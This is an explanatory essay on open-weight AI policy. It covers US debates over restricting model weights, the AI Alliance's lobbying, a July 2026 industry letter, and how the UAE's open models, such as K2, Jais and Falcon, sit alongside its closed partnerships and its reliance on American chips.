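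Marginal risk is the danger a new technology adds to the danger people already face. Suppose an open model can explain how to forge an invoice. If a search engine gives the same explanation, the marginal risk is small, even though forgery is harmful. If the model can also produce thousands of convincing forgeries an hour, the marginal risk is larger. The standard is sensible but hard to apply before a release, when there is the least evidence.

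The NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the US government should not restrict the weights of open models "at this time" and should watch for specific risks. The AI Alliance welcomed this, although the wording leaves room for later restrictions. When another US agency suggested that developers should be able to withdraw access to a misused model, the AI Alliance replied that such a requirement was "inconsistent with the very nature of open foundation models". It wanted businesses that deploy models to share the responsibility.

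The alliance also opposed two state bills. One of them, California's SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The alliance argued that it would burden open development and make people more reliant on proprietary systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

In June 2025 the alliance's trade association called New York's RAISE Act a likely "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in the state. The AI Alliance (2025) objected that developers would have to foresee and prevent misuse by people they could not control. It also thought the computation used in training was a poor measure of danger, since small models were catching up with large ones. New York's governor signed the bill that December, after agreeing on changes with legislators.

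MBZUAI had little directly at stake in either bill, because both set their main threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, about fifty times the number used to pre-train the largest K2 Horizon model.

The alliance's broadest statement is its March 2025 submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The AI Alliance (2025) asked for a permanent national computing resource for researchers, for federal agencies to use open models where feasible, and for no export controls on open models. It still thought a formal definition of "open-source AI" was premature, so it used "open" for models with public weights and a licence that allows research and commercial use. Under that definition, Jais 2 is as open as K2, although only K2 comes with training data.

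The AI Alliance's plans for 2026 and 2027 include publicity, briefings for Congress and a modern equivalent of the "Framework for Global Electronic Commerce", a 1997 American policy paper that urged governments to let private companies lead on internet trade.

### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026 a group of companies made a similar case in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The headline of Shepard's (2026) news report, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, linked the letter's timing to Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, according to Microsoft.

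IBM, Meta, AMD, Intel and Hugging Face signed. More surprisingly, so did OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which had stayed out of the alliance at its launch. Anthropic is not on the list. The industry split of 2023 has therefore narrowed, at least on whether governments should prohibit open weights, although signing did not oblige anyone to release a model.

The signatories asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, as well as shared datasets and testing tools, and opposed "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation, the training of one model on another's output. This matters to MBZUAI because models from Mistral, Alibaba and OpenAI generated much of the text used to train K2. The signatories distinguished distillation from unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models, which they thought governments should address with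 targeted rules.

MBZUAI did not sign the letter, and neither did the AI Alliance, G42 or the Technology Innovation Institute (TII). Their absence is weak evidence of disagreement, because no university signed and the letter is about American leadership. But foreign companies such as Mistral and Siemens did sign, so G42's nationality alone would not necessarily have kept it from signing.

### Have MBZUAI or the UAE taken a position on regulation?

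Eric Xing has defended openness in general terms. He and the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, signed Meta's 2023 statement supporting open innovation. At Davos, Xing argued that closed systems limit understanding without preventing misuse, according to MBZUAI's *Eric Xing explores the ‘next phase of intelligence’ at Davos*. He described open source as a way of sharing knowledge so that people can "use it, study it, understand it, and improve it".

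Neither of these is a position on a particular law. The alliance's filings can't be taken as a member's position either, because the alliance says they do not represent individual members.

The UAE government has also signalled an interest in helping to write rules that limit AI. *Forging the Future of AI Together* (2024), a brochure from the UAE Embassy in Washington, twice quotes a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the UAE could be the world's "regulatory sandbox" for AI and later "spearhead global rules" limiting its use. The embassy evidently welcomed the idea. A government with that aim may not want to promise that open weights will be exempt.

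### Open models and closed partners

The UAE's National AI Strategy 2031 aims to make the country one of the world's leading AI powers, according to The National's *UAE’s MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a smaller AI system* (2025). Open models are one way the country pursues this goal. MBZUAI makes K2 and helps make Jais, while the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) makes Falcon. In 2024 TII's parent, the Advanced Technology Research Council, pledged $300 million to a foundation for open work on Falcon, according to TII's *The UAE’s big bet on openness is paying off*.

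In 2023 TII initially wanted royalties from companies that made money from Falcon 40B, but it soon switched the model to Apache 2.0. It released many later Falcon versions, including Falcon H1, under its own licence, which allows commercial use but adds an acceptable-use policy. K2's Apache licence restricts users less than TII's own licence does.

Meanwhile, G42 has partnered with American companies with closed models. It chose Microsoft's cloud in 2022 and later agreed to use OpenAI's models in energy, finance and healthcare, according to the UAE Embassy. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. A year later, G42 and OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

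The state also invests through MGX, a technology fund that Mubadala and G42 helped found in March 2024. MGX joined OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle in the American Stargate project in January 2025, and in June 2026 it raised close to $50 billion. That is more than 160 times the Falcon pledge, though the two are not directly comparable, because much of MGX's money comes from outside investors and will pay for infrastructure that can run open or closed models. MGX is also working on a large data centre campus in France with Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models.

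The same people in Abu Dhabi back both open and closed AI. Sheikh Tahnoon, who reconstituted MBZUAI's board, chairs both G42 and MGX. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who chairs MBZUAI's board, is MGX's vice chairman. Their choices look like a hedge: the UAE has partnerships and a share of the profits if closed models stay ahead, and it still has K2 and Falcon if a supplier cuts it off.

Washington cannot take back an AI model that Abu Dhabi has already downloaded or trained, but it can refuse to license further chip shipments. Just loading the largest K2 Horizon model requires at least ten Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and the embassy stresses in its brochure that G42's technology partnerships follow American export licensing rules.

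### Where openness serves the UAE

Control is the clearest benefit. Like the Abu Dhabi hospital in the earlier example, a ministry can use an open model without sending its records abroad, and it can keep using a downloaded model even if the developer raises its prices or goes out of business. MBZUAI (2026) called K2 Think V2 a milestone for the UAE's "technological sovereignty". The argument applies equally to American customers, who the signatories of the July letter said should not have to depend on a single provider.

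Openness also helps with Arabic. A foreign company may not find it worthwhile to build a good model of Gulf dialect, but a developer in Cairo or Muscat can adapt Jais without asking permission. The embassy's brochure presents Jais as a service to more than 400 million Arabic speakers and a means of cultural preservation. One country can pay for the expensive initial training, and others can do the cheaper local adaptation.

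Openness is also likely to help with recruitment, because many academics want to publish their work. The UAE offers long-term visas to skilled foreigners, and Fortune (2025) described the country as aligning itself with "U.S.-style norms around intellectual freedom and open research". A researcher might choose MBZUAI over a secretive company for its openness, but good salaries and plentiful computing power also attract people, and the effects are hard to separate.

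Finally, a free model makes its maker better known abroad. Sheikh Tahnoon described K2 Think as a step in advancing AI "from the UAE to the world", according to The National. In MBZUAI's *Q&A with Eric Xing* (2024), Xing presented the UAE as a "neutral, safe platform" for international work on AI, a claim that is easier to believe when people in any country can download the resulting models.

### American leadership or Emirati independence?

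In its March 2025 submission, the alliance treated foreign users mainly as customers for American technology. It told the White House that open models empower "global partners to build upon U.S. innovations". It also wanted American diplomats to bring other countries' AI policies into line with US practice. In its earlier comment on misuse, the alliance warned that the United States could fall behind countries with more open policies, and the UAE wants to be one of the countries that move ahead.

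Xing spoke quite differently at the launch of K2 Think, telling The National that the UAE now had "home-grown technology" as good as the best from OpenAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek. But MBZUAI had built that version on Alibaba's Qwen. This is the outcome the alliance warns Washington about, since a developer who cannot get a good American open model may well use a Chinese one. MBZUAI then trained its own base model, K2-V2, rather than switching to an American one.

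The two sides still want much the same thing on policy. If Washington put export controls on open models, American developers would lose users abroad and the UAE would lose access to their new releases. But the alliance's specific request covers only models, so it does not address the UAE's most serious dependence, which is on chips.

A sharper conflict would arise if the US government acted on the argument about leadership, for example by supporting only American open models. K2 would then be a competitor. The alliance's submission doesn't call for such a policy, but an argument based on national advantage gives a foreign member little protection against one.

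The alliance seems to address both audiences at once. On the same web page, it advertises a Washington event on open source and "US AI Model Leadership" alongside a campaign for a "fully open source sovereign AI foundation". The campaign's targets include more than $100 million and 10,000 GPU-years of donated computing (one GPU-year is one chip running for a year). That much computing would be enough to pre-train the largest K2 Horizon model about 60 times. The alliance does not say on the page how much it has raised. Project Tapestry, with its national partners and locally controlled models, suits the UAE much better than the speeches about American leadership.

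### Is there one Gulf approach?

Saudi Arabia has a similar mixture of open and closed AI. Its sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, a company launched in May 2025 to build data centres and AI models. Humain took over ALLaM, an Arabic model that began at the Saudi data authority. Anyone can download a version with 7 billion parameters, but Humain launched a chatbot in 2025 on a larger version with 34 billion. Like G42, Humain needs American permission to buy advanced chips, and it received an authorisation of the same size in November 2025.

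Qatar's Fanar comes from a public research institute, an arrangement closer to MBZUAI's. The institute built one version on Google's open-weight Gemma and published it. Qatar was expected to launch Fanar 3.0 later in 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Middle East Leads Global Sovereign AI Race, UAE Tops Counterpoint Index*. Oman planned to expand its model, Mu'een, through a ministry, while Kuwait and Bahrain were still planning theirs.

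So Gulf governments share an interest in state-backed Arabic AI but have no common standard of openness. The UAE goes furthest, because K2 comes with so much of its training data. Yet the Counterpoint Research index in that report credits the UAE's first place in the region to Falcon H1 and mentions MBZUAI only as a contributor. The index covers the first half of 2026, before K2 Horizon came out. It also measures progress towards sovereign AI, and a country can have a sovereign model without publishing anything.

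### Two objections to state-backed open models

Nobody can recall model weights once they are published. In the 2024 consultation, the Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) therefore urged the government to stop the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The signatories of the July letter accept that weights can't be recalled and add that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They reply that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can also leak or fail.

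Xing replied at Davos that knowledge alone is not enough to do physical harm. An attacker also needs materials and a laboratory, he said, and societies already have checks on both. This is a good answer for many weapons but a poor one for hacking and fraud, which an attacker can carry out from a computer. The defenders' argument has a weakness too, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a hospital with old software and a small IT department may take months to fix the flaws it knows about.

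The marginal risk from K2 is probably small for now, because other open-weight models have similar abilities. But this defence gets weaker as the UAE gets closer to its goal. If MBZUAI released the most capable model in the world, it could no longer argue that similar abilities were available elsewhere.

The other objection is that open models may improve a state's reputation without making the state more open. The UAE bans political parties and punishes criticism of its rulers, and releasing models for download does not change that. Publicity for the UAE's models has also exaggerated how open they are. In September 2025 MBZUAI called K2 Think "fully open source", including its training data, but this was not true of the Qwen model it was built on. Four months later, MBZUAI and its partners described K2 Think V2 as the first version to be open from end to end.

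The best reply is that outsiders can use what the university publishes regardless of the state's motives, as the ETH Zurich researchers did when they challenged K2 Think's test scores. A university that wanted only good publicity would have had reason to withhold its training data.

That reply covers the model but not how a government uses it. If an Emirati ministry used K2 to sort visa applications, anyone could download K2 and test it for bias against certain nationalities, but they could not see the ministry's instructions to the model, the applications it rejected or whether an official ever checked the results.
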